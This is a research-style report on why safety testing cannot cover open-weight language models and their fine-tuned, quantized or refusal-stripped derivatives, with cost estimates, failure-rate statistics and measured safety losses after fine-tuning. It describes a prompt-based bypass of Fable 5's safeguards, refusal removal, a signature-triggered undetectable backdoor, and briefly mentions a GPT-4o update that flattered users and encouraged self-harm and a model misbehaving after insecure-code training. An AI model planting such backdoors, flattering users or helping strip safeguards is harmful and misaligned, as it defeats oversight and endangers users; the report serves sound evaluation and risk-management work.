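# Safety evaluation of open and privately fine-tuned language models at scale

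## Open weights, fine-tuning and the chain from developer to user

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. They can then run the model on their own computer, alter it and pass the altered version on without asking the company that trained it. Much safety testing assumes instead that one company keeps the model on its own servers, tests each version and decides who may use it. Open-weight models have far more versions than anyone can test, and many of these never leave a private machine. It therefore matters what evaluators can still learn from testing, and who should be responsible for the safety of versions that go untested.

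### What a developer releases

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software that does the arithmetic is fairly generic. What the model has learned, including anything about refusing requests, is stored in the weights, which are just a large file. According to *Qwen3.6-27B*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), a model with 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba takes up 55.6 GB on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That is about two bytes per weight.

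People often call open-weight models "open source", mostly wrongly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, developers usually publish the weights without the training code or data, and some attach licences that restrict use, as Meta does with its Llama models. In an intermediate arrangement, a company can let customers fine-tune a model on its servers without giving them the weights. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. An outside tester is therefore likely to have a model's weights but know little about how it was trained.

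*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

### Ways to change a model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and the main obstacle is memory. The machine has to hold the weights, a gradient for each weight (the direction in which to adjust it) and the optimizer's running record of earlier adjustments. For a model of about 2 billion parameters, the software company Red Hat (2026) measured 5 GB for the weights, 5 GB for the gradients and 10 GB for the optimizer, not counting the intermediate results of the computation. At the same ratio, a 27-billion-parameter model would need more than 200 GB, and therefore several data-centre processors.

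Adapters avoid most of this by keeping the original weights fixed and training only a small set of added numbers. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), pairs each weight matrix W it adapts with two smaller matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B can be 4,096 by 8 and A 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The chip maker NVIDIA suggests 100 to 1,000 training examples. FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis*, from a project on models for finance, puts one run on an 8-billion-parameter model at about $15 of processor time, compared with $162 for tuning a small closed model through Google's service and $312 through OpenAI's. Large models still need a lot of memory. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, lists 237 GB for a 405-billion-parameter model, even with the weights compressed to 4 bits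 each.

Quantizing a model means storing each weight with fewer bits, which loses some precision. It needs no new training, and an ordinary computer can often do it. The version of the Alibaba model that Willison ran at home was 16.8 GB, or about 5 bits per weight, compared with 16 in the original.

Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging them. It requires enough memory and disk space to hold the models, but no training.

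Weight editing changes chosen weights directly, for example to replace a fact or suppress a behaviour. It can take little compute, but it is hard to know which weights to change. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that edits also tend to have side effects and to generalise poorly. Software may soon provide some of the necessary skill. Willison (2026) describes work by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues in which frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, read and modified the raw weights of a model given to them as text. A model must be very small to fit into a prompt, so this is some way from editing a 27-billion-parameter file.

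The result of any of these operations is a derivative of the base model, and the person or organisation that makes the derivative is a modifier.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

A safeguard is anything intended to stop harmful use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a closed model released in June 2026, which were both inside the model and around it. Anthropic trained the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Around it, Anthropic placed classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like harmful hacking. Staff could also study patterns of misuse afterwards.

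The inside safeguards are part of the weights, so they are downloaded with the model. The copy still refuses what the original refused, and if the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, the copy lacks that knowledge too. Further training can strip out the refusals, however. The surrounding safeguards stay on the developer's servers. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, which may be worth doing for honest users, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone with the model can trivially disable it. The developer also cannot monitor a local model, meaning one that runs on hardware its user controls.

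### What a safety evaluation tests

A safety evaluation tests what harmful things a model can do, or what it will do when asked. If a model refuses to write code that attacks a hospital's network, the tester learns something about its refusals but nothing about whether it could have written the code. Someone who then removes the refusals changes what the model will do when asked, but may leave its abilities unchanged.

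Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Anthropic's Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and once wrote code that demonstrated an attack. The model therefore failed as far as what it would do was concerned. Anthropic then compared abilities and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration, so the bypass had given an attacker little new capability. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it is sound to establish whether a safeguard failed and then assess how much the failure helps an attacker. CTC at West Point, a counter-terrorism research centre, describes a benchmark that compares models on both counts, under the names "disposition" and "operational uplift".

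A model's abilities also depend on what the user attaches to it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when its prompt included a textbook or a scientific paper.

A tampering evaluation tests a model's safety after modifying it as a hostile user might, for instance by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires a tampering evaluation, because anyone can make such changes after release.

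### One model and the people who handle it

Suppose a company trains a model with 27 billion parameters, names it Tern, tests it and publishes the weights. A volunteer downloads them, quantizes them from about 55 GB to 17 GB and uploads the smaller version to a hosting site for people without large machines. A clinic in Wales trains an adapter for Tern on its own consultation notes, which are in Welsh and English. It does this on a server in its own building and publishes nothing. A stranger takes the original weights, removes the refusals, quantizes the result and uploads it to the same site under a new name. The site distributes that copy along with the others, and a user downloads it and runs it offline on a laptop.

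| Who | Role | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Original developer | Training data, its own test results, public download counts and public derivatives | Private derivatives; what anyone asks the model |
| The volunteer | Modifier | The released weights, comments and downloads on the volunteer's own page | Training data; how people use the small version |
| The clinic | Modifier | Its notes, its adapter, its staff's questions and the answers | Training data; changes in refusals, unless it tests for them |
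| The stranger | Modifier | The alteration and its effects in any tests the stranger runs | Who ends up using the copy, and for what |
| The site | Distributor | The file, the uploader's account, the description, the download count | Anything that happens after the download |
| The person with the laptop | User | Questions, answers and the site's page about the model | Often, how the copy came about |

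Only the clinic knows that its model exists. If it had rented machines or paid for a fine-tuning service, the chain would also include a hosting provider, which is a company that runs or fine-tunes models for customers on its own machines, or rents them the machines. The laptop's makers are also part of the chain. A large platform is a company that controls several layers, such as chips, cloud, operating system or app store, and it may have leverage over the user that the distributor lacks.

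The invented chain is close to the real one. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, a community account for repackaged models had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. DeepSeek had the largest share of any original developer, at 9.6%. The laptop is realistic too. Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (2026) describes 27 billion parameters as an excellent size for a reasonably well-equipped laptop.

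The stranger in the example both removes the model's refusals and repackages it, but different people usually do these two jobs. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models without refusals on Hugging Face, counted at least 1,055 accounts that removed refusals and at least 1,011 that repackaged the results. Only 24% of the accounts that removed refusals also repackaged models. The repackagers worked from public files, with no sign of coordination, and some took requests. On average, each altered model reappeared in 2.4 compressed versions. The person who removes a model's refusals may never have communicated with the person who makes it easier to use, which will complicate any attempt to hold one of them responsible.

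The distributor knows a good deal about a model's files but little about how the model behaves. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) lists what Hugging Face records for each model: a name that includes the author's, the number of downloads and likes, the kind of task, the date and a set of tags. One tag gives the parent model, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses it to trace derivatives. The site's metadata is often incomplete, so Longpre and colleagues had to hire annotators to establish, among other things, which models derived from which.

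### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI ended the problem by restoring the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped offering that model, every existing copy would still work.

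Removing a model from Hugging Face or GitHub is a significant barrier for casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though a determined person can look for a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. Repackaging makes such copies plentiful. 10a Labs observed that after a site deletes an upload, compressed versions remain under other accounts and on other sites. The makers of Tern can publish a corrected version, but they can't make the clinic install it, and the stranger doesn't want to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release one-directional for this reason, since a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't reverse the decision.

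### Why people publish and modify weights anyway

A developer's power to recall a hosted model means that customers can lose access through no fault of their own, a risk they avoid if they have the weights on their own disks. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5's users were without it for nearly three weeks, until it came back on 1 July with an additional classifier.

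Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August, emphasises independence from suppliers and lower costs. It argues that a business can use a small specialised model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems. Many signatories have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell chips, cloud services or software that cheap models make more useful. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

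The clinic runs its own copy of the model in the building so that patients' notes never go to another company's server, and so that it can adapt the model to Welsh medical notes without waiting for a large developer to take an interest. Tse and colleagues add that open models can be used in places with no reliable internet connection. They also explain that some research on how models function internally is impossible through a company's interface, and that outsiders can check a developer's claims only if they have access to the model. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety studies of a model near the frontier. The developer also gets testing and improvements from people it does not pay.

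Even people who remove refusals from models have mixed purposes. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications built on models without refusals and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, designed for purposes such as fraud or malware. The other 75% were ambiguous because they were general chatbots, document tools and security software that could serve honest or dishonest users.

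## Why testing every model is infeasible

The argument that nobody can test every open-weight model has four premises: there are too many models, a serious test of each one costs too much, no test is complete, and many models are not visible to any tester. These premises are not equally strong, and more money would help with some of the problems far more than others.

### How many models there are

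Hugging Face's report of 14 August 2026, as summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), counted 2.96 million public model repositories, up from 2.43 million in January. A repository is the page and folder that hold one model's files. The total grew by about 530,000 in seven months, or 2,500 a day. In late October, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960, so growth had not slowed.

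A safety tester could ignore a large part of that total, because many repositories do not contain language models. The models trending on Hugging Face in October included image generators, a speech synthesiser, a model that outlines objects in photographs and one that forecasts time series. Robotics ranked fortieth among some fifty task categories in 2022 and now ranks second, behind text generation, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of Hugging Face's autumn report. Some models that do process language are also of little concern. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can search for similar sentences, and it cannot write text.

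Other repositories are near-copies. The AI Wire mentions 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The Qwen team published only 54 of them. Most repositories also have hardly any users.

None of these counts isolates the language models capable enough to do serious harm, so the number of such models is unknown. The Qwen family gives some idea of the scale. Constellation Research quotes the August report as counting 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. By the end of November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网, roughly in line with that daily rate.

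Even if only one Qwen derivative in ten deserved a serious test, about 15,000 would have been waiting in August, with 18 to 21 more arriving every day. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one of the best-documented public efforts to test AI agents, covered nine models in the round for which it published its costs. A tester of Qwen derivatives would have to test twice that many models every day, for a single family, before starting on the backlog. There would therefore still be too many models to test after a drastic cut in the numbers, though the headline figure of three million overstates the problem.

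### What a serious test costs

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Ghosh et al., 2026) gathers the published costs of testing AI models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 testing 9 models across 9 benchmarks, which covered coding, web navigation, science and customer service. These benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. The tests included 21,730 attempts at tasks, at an average cost of $1.84 per attempt and about $4,400 per model.

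Costs vary widely around the average. One run of GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 for one agent, including grading by a second model.

Most of these prices cover a single run, which is weak evidence because a model chooses its words partly at random and its results can vary between runs. On τ-bench, a customer service test, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it must succeed on all eight runs. This variation matters for safety because a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the fifth attempt. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that running everything eight times would have raised the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

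Multiplying these figures by the number of models gives a rough estimate of what testing every model would cost. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical test a hundred times cheaper than the leaderboard's.

| Test | Cost per model | All 2.96 million repositories | New Qwen derivatives, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks, one run | $4,400 | $13 billion | $0.8 to 0.9 million |
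| The same, eight runs | $36,000 | $105 billion | $6.4 to 7.5 million |
| A test at a hundredth of the one-run price | $44 | $130 million | $8,000 to 9,300 |

These sums are illustrative, too high in some respects and too low in others. The leaderboard mostly tested large commercial models at their makers' prices, such as $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Running a small open model on the tester's own machine costs much closer to the lower price. Many derivatives could not complete an agent task at all, and a tester would soon notice and stop.

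However, the nine benchmarks measure general competence, and skill at booking flights is little evidence of whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires experts in the dangerous subject. They have to write tasks that are realistic but not hazardous in themselves, and judge whether an answer would really work. They may also have to attempt the tasks to provide a human baseline. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills by the evaluation organisation METR, human experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, or up to 568 hours in total. Testers can reuse a human baseline for later models, but experts have to judge each new model's answers. A tampering evaluation also requires testers to modify each model, perhaps in several ways, and test every result.

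Testing a derivative can also cost far more than making it. The FinLoRA project trained an adapter for about $15, while one pass through the nine benchmarks costs $4,400, almost 300 times as much. A quantized copy costs even less to make than an adapter. Researchers met a mild form of this problem with Pythia, a set of 16 models. Its developers released 154 training snapshots of each model, 2,464 versions in all, so that others could study how models learn. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Perlitz and others that testing so many versions may cost more than training the models did.

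Whether testing every model costs too much depends on the kind of test. A short list of questions with short answers can cost as little as $44 a model, and a large company could easily afford to run such a test on every new Qwen derivative. But no safety institute or university is likely to have the budget to run repeated agent tests, or tests that need experts, on hundreds of thousands of models. According to Ghosh and colleagues, money already limits such groups before technical ability does when they try to test frontier agents independently, and there are only a few dozen of those models to consider.

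### What a clean result can show

Even with an unlimited budget, a tester who ran a model through thousands of trials without a failure could not rule out failures. Simple statistics show how high the failure rate could still be.

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a trial, for instance by giving real help with a harmful request. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the tester's upper bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

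So 300 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 such trials. If a single trial fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be safe, because a model that receives a million requests of the relevant kind would fail about 100 times.

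The Holistic Agent Leaderboard made about 2,400 attempts per model. If those had been safety trials with no failures, they would have ruled out failure rates above roughly 1 in 800. At the leaderboard's average price, running 30,000 trials on one model would cost $55,000. Doing the same for all the Qwen derivatives that appear in a single day would cost $10 million or more.

The bound also holds only for requests like those in the test. Suppose the Welsh clinic's adapted model from the earlier example goes through 30,000 trials, of which only 30 are in Welsh. Even if it passes every trial, its failure rate in Welsh could still be nearly 10%, and half the clinic's notes may be in Welsh. The same problem arises for any subject, style of request or length of conversation that the test covers thinly.

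Hostile users make the problem worse because they search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, as Amazon researchers did with Anthropic's Fable 5. A failure that ordinary users would meet once in a million requests may take a determined person an afternoon to find, and after that it can happen every time.

Another weakness of tests of what a model can do is that they measure more than the model. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of its progress and feeds results back to it. Ghosh and colleagues say agent benchmarks measure the combination of the model, the scaffold and the amount of text the agent may produce. On GAIA, one agent built on OpenAI's o3 model cost $2,828 to test and solved 28.5% of the tasks, while a different agent solved 57.6% for $1,686. Different models may account for part of that gap, but a tester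 who had seen only the first result would have underestimated what was possible on those tasks.

More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the leaderboard's runs, so a tester cannot assume that a model's score at maximum effort is its ceiling. The tester has to search for the combination of prompt, tools and effort that produces the model's best performance, and has no way of knowing when the search is complete. For an open-weight model the search never ends, because users can keep attaching new tools to the weights for years after release. The model described earlier, which could answer questions about biological threats once it had a textbook in its prompt, is a simple example of this.

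The tests can also give wrong results. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench. On two other benchmarks, the test environment had faults in about 40% of runs. Such faults can make a capable model look incapable. In a test for dangerous abilities, that mistake is more harmful than making an incapable model look capable.

Testing is still useful. A few hundred trials will expose a model that complies with most harmful requests, as many derivatives do. Casper and colleagues count thousands of language models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Incomplete testing matters most when somebody wants to certify that a model is safe.

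### Backdoors that testing cannot find

More trials help to find the failures discussed so far, if slowly, but they do not help at all with some backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can build a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

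The proof uses digital signatures, a tool from cryptography. Someone who holds a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check that the signature is valid, but nobody without the key can feasibly produce a valid one. Suppose a dishonest supplier sells a bank a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The supplier starts with a normal model and adds a component that treats one part of each application as a message and the other part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the component returns whatever decision the supplier wants. Otherwise, it passes the application to the normal model. Tiny changes to the numbers on the form can encode the signature, so a signed application looks ordinary.

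Without the key, the bank cannot construct a valid signature, and its chance of producing one by accident is negligible, so every application it tests will get the honest model's answer. Any practical method of finding an input on which the two models differ could also be used to forge signatures. Finding the backdoor by testing is therefore at least as hard as breaking the signature scheme, which is assumed to be secure.

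Under the 3/n bound, a million clean trials would support a failure rate below 3 in a million. That would be true for ordinary applicants, but the supplier's friends would still get their loans every time.

Unlike the bank's model, an open-weight model gives the tester the weights as well as the answers, so someone who examined the whole model might notice a component that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues also showed, again under cryptographic assumptions, how to plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the complete model and its training data, for certain simple kinds of network and training method. This rules out a general method of inspection that would work on any network. It does not establish that every language model could hide a backdoor from full inspection, because the networks in the result are much simpler than a modern language model.

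The proofs show what is possible but don't estimate how often anyone plants a backdoor. Someone who wants a model to write malware can remove its refusals without cryptography. A backdoor is useful to someone who wants other people to trust and run the model. Casper and colleagues note that long supply chains give any one participant a chance to add a backdoor, and derivatives have long supply chains. In the Tern example, the volunteer who publishes the smaller version would be well placed to add one, and the users would have chosen that version for its convenience.

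### Models outside a tester's view

The numbers above cover only public models. The AI Wire notes the August report's caveat that activity on Hugging Face does not measure private deployments. The counts exclude the clinic's adapter and any other model that its maker keeps on a private machine.

Even publicly available models are hard to count. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba counted more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure from the same week. The two may be counting different things, and Alibaba may include models on other sites. But if the developer and the main distributor can differ by about 150,000 on the best-known family of open models, nobody has a complete list of models for a universal testing programme to work through.

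Public models are also becoming harder to understand from their descriptions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that model cards, the documents that describe them, get shorter from one generation of derivatives to the next and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Even when testers can find a model, they may have to guess how its developer modified it.

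This premise is the hardest of the four to overcome. A tester with enough money can run more trials and hire more experts, but still cannot test a file they do not know about.

### Cheaper tests and automated testers

One objection is that most of these obstacles are temporary. The cost of running a model of given ability keeps falling, and agents can now do software work that would take a skilled person a day. An agent could download each new model, write test questions, try different tools and prompts, read the answers and file a report. It could do this for models that no human tester would get round to.

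Much of this is right. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网. If an agent can publish a model, it can presumably download and test one. Open models are also cheaper to test than the leaderboard's average suggests. On one software engineering benchmark, the open model GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at $3.99 each, while Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41 each. If costs fell a hundredfold, even the nine agent benchmarks would cost as little as the last row of the table, where testing all new Qwen derivatives costs less than $10,000 a day. The cost argument depends on present prices, so on its own it will probably fail eventually.

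This will probably take longer than the fall in prices suggests, for two reasons. The first is that evaluators keep needing harder tests. HELM, a broad set of language tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost about $100,000 for 30 models, or $3,300 each. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $4,400 per model. Running a model became much cheaper between the two, but evaluators spent the savings on longer and more realistic tasks because models had become able to do them. The comparison is loose because the tests have little in common, but that difference reflects the need for harder tests. A tester in 2026 who used only the 2022 tests would save a great deal of money but learn nothing about whether a model can break into a computer network.

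The longer tasks are also harder to shorten. Ghosh and colleagues report that researchers can shrink the older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, and there is no general method for shortening tests in which the agent must train a model. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench that costs less than half as much as the full one because it doesn't run the code that the agent writes, but this version no longer tests whether the code reproduces a paper's results.

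The other reason is that cheap automation also increases the number of models. The fall in prices that lets an agent test a derivative for $44 also lets another agent make derivatives for a few cents. If testing becomes a hundred times cheaper while the number of models grows tenfold, the total cost of testing falls only by a factor of ten. Nobody knows whether the cost of testing each model will fall faster than the number of models grows, but it might.

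Sharing results would save money too. Ghosh and colleagues point out that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately for the same evaluation. They promote a common format, Every Eval Ever, so that one group can build on another's results. This works best for well-known models that several groups want to test, since an obscure derivative usually has no earlier results to share.

Automated testers would also improve completeness. They could make 30,000 trials routine and would probably find failures that human testers miss. But the number of trials needed still rises in proportion to the assurance wanted, so bounding the failure rate at 1 in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. Someone must also check the automated tester, which, like a person, can misjudge an answer or fail to draw out an ability. A faster tester would not help find the signature backdoor, because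 the security of signatures assumes an adversary who can make an enormous number of attempts.

An automated tester also cannot examine a model that nobody gives it. If the software were free and easy to use, the clinic might well run it on its own adapter and learn something useful about its refusals. The stranger who removed Tern's refusals could run it too, but would want the model to fail.

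## Whether a safety result carries over to modified versions

If a test result for a base model also held for its derivatives, one test could cover thousands of models, including private ones that testers will never see. Testing Tern, for example, would also cover the volunteer's small copy, the clinic's adapter and the stranger's altered version. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that results don't transfer, because a few hundred dollars of further training can remove a model's safety training. They are right about refusals, but abilities and flaws are harder to remove, so a test of the base model is still informative about those.

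### What it means for a result to carry over

Let s(M) be a base model's score on some test, where a higher score means more danger. For refusals, s could be the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. Let C be a class of derivatives, such as "copies of M quantized to 4 bits" or "adapters for M trained on ordinary office documents". The result for M carries over to C, with tolerance ε, if

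s(D) ≤ s(M) + ε for every derivative D in C.

Requiring every derivative to stay within the bound is stricter than necessary when the modifiers mean no harm. In that case, it is enough that at most a small fraction δ of the derivatives break it. If Tern fulfils 5% of harmful requests, ε is 2 percentage points and δ is 1%, at least 99% of derivatives must fulfil no more than 7%. The fraction doesn't matter if the modifiers are hostile, because they can try many modifications and keep the most dangerous result. The bound then has to hold for the worst derivative they can make with their resources.

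For capabilities, s is the best performance a tester can get from the model. A finding that the model can do something dangerous carries over unless the modification destroys the ability. Safety testers usually hope to carry over the opposite finding, that the model cannot do it, but this is valid only if the modification adds nothing relevant.

For refusals, a modification can move the score in either direction, so only measurement can settle how far a result carries over.

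If testers find a hidden flaw in the base model, such as a backdoor or a weakness that a certain kind of prompt exploits, they can check whether the derivative still has it. Finding no hidden flaws is only weak evidence that the base model has none, since testing cannot reveal every backdoor, and it is no evidence about flaws that a later modifier added.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average. The effect also appeared in a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on school arithmetic problems. These models are now obsolete, but other researchers have found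 the same effect in later ones.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how reliably researchers can measure the loss of safety. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, after removing anything related to safety. They saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They repeated every run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Together with some further runs described below, this produced 150 versions. Each version received 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a separate model judged whether it had fulfilled them.

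Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests fulfilled for both models and both datasets. The increase varied even between runs that differed only in their random seed. The largest gap was for Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset, where one seed led to a score of 0.73 (about 321 of 440 requests fulfilled) and another to 0.82 (about 361). Part of the difference came from randomness in the answers, since scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model five times. They generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

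This variation makes it hard to carry a safety result over even between models fine-tuned the same way. Copies of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on Dolly for four passes with these settings form about as narrow a class of derivatives as anyone could define, yet their scores still spread over nine points. Two clinics could use the same method and data and get models that differ by that much. A test of one clinic's model would then support a claim about the other's only with a wide tolerance.

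To look for the cause, Fraser and colleagues also had Llama answer the questions in each dataset, then fine-tuned it on its own answers using the same training procedure. Most of the loss of safety disappeared, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before. The loss therefore seems to depend mainly on how far the content or format of the training data differs from what the model would have written. Earlier work that they cite found the largest losses from examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats, which few people modifying a model would think of as dangerous.

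Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves outside that task. In an experiment by Jan Betley and others, which Fraser and colleagues also describe, a model trained to write insecure code began to misbehave when asked unrelated questions. A tester who checked only the subject of the fine-tuning would miss such a change.

The measurements are limited because both models were small, all the requests were in English, and "fulfilled" covers answers of very different seriousness. When asked for insults to use against a relative, one Llama derivative made a harmless remark about the economy, which the judge counted as compliance, while a Mistral derivative listed obscenities. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, through OpenAI's own service, its harmfulness score went down. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during fine-tuning or when the model answers.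 No one adds such safeguards for a person who fine-tunes a model at home.

### Derivatives that people have published

Laboratory fine-tunes use a few standard datasets, whereas the public makes derivatives for all kinds of purposes. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested some of these public derivatives. In January 2026 they collected 2,688 derivatives of four small base models from Hugging Face. They kept the 1,298 whose descriptions contained certain keywords, had a language model grade the descriptions, and then chose a varied set by hand from the better-documented ones. Their main comparison covers twelve models from two families. Some of the twelve are unsafe by design, and one is Meta's Llama model from before its safety training. We therefore can't infer anything about the typical derivative on Hugging Face from the averages.

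Each model was tested on 15 public benchmarks. The table shows the change in score from the official chat model, in points on a 100-point scale. A negative number means the model did worse.

| Derivative | Purpose of the training | Resisting harmful requests | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | | |
| Raw model | None (precedes safety training) | −17.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
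| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using content-safety data | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
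| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful | Following harmful instructions | −2.7 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| DynaGuard | Checking other models' conversations | +0.5 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Some derivatives became less safe and others became safer. On harmful requests, the Llama group's score fell by 4.9 points on average, while the Qwen group's rose by 0.7. The variation between derivatives matters more than either average, because nobody could have predicted from the official model's score whether a given derivative would end up 14 points worse or 18 points better. Knowing the purpose of the training would not have helped much either, since two models trained to write code lost 3.1 and 13.5 points.

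Aegis scored 14.2 points below the official model even though its maker trained it on content-safety data. Han and Takahashi's measurements of the weights suggest why. At the layer they examined, the weights of Aegis, the raw model and code-instruct each differ from the official model's by 18.3%, while those of the other five Llama derivatives differ by less than 4%. The makers of Aegis and code-instruct probably started from the raw model. If so, their models never had the official model's refusals. Without the raw model and Aegis, the average loss in the Llama group falls to just over one point. Carrying a result over therefore requires knowing which model was the parent, because "Llama 3.2 1B" can mean the raw model or the official one.

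A small change in a model's weights can produce a large change in its behaviour. Qwen3-1.7B-FC differs from its parent by only 0.1% at the layer measured, yet it refuses far more requests, both harmful and harmless. A distributor could easily compute how far a derivative's weights have moved, but that would be a poor substitute for testing the derivative.

The individual scores are rough. The three language models that judged the answers all gave the same label in only 22.4% of cases, so a difference of two or three points should carry little weight. The derivative with its refusals removed lost only 1.9 points, which is odd, but the official Llama model had little to lose because it scored only 55.8 out of 100. Han and Takahashi also ran every test with standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests. A user at home can leave these out, so the real losses may be larger.

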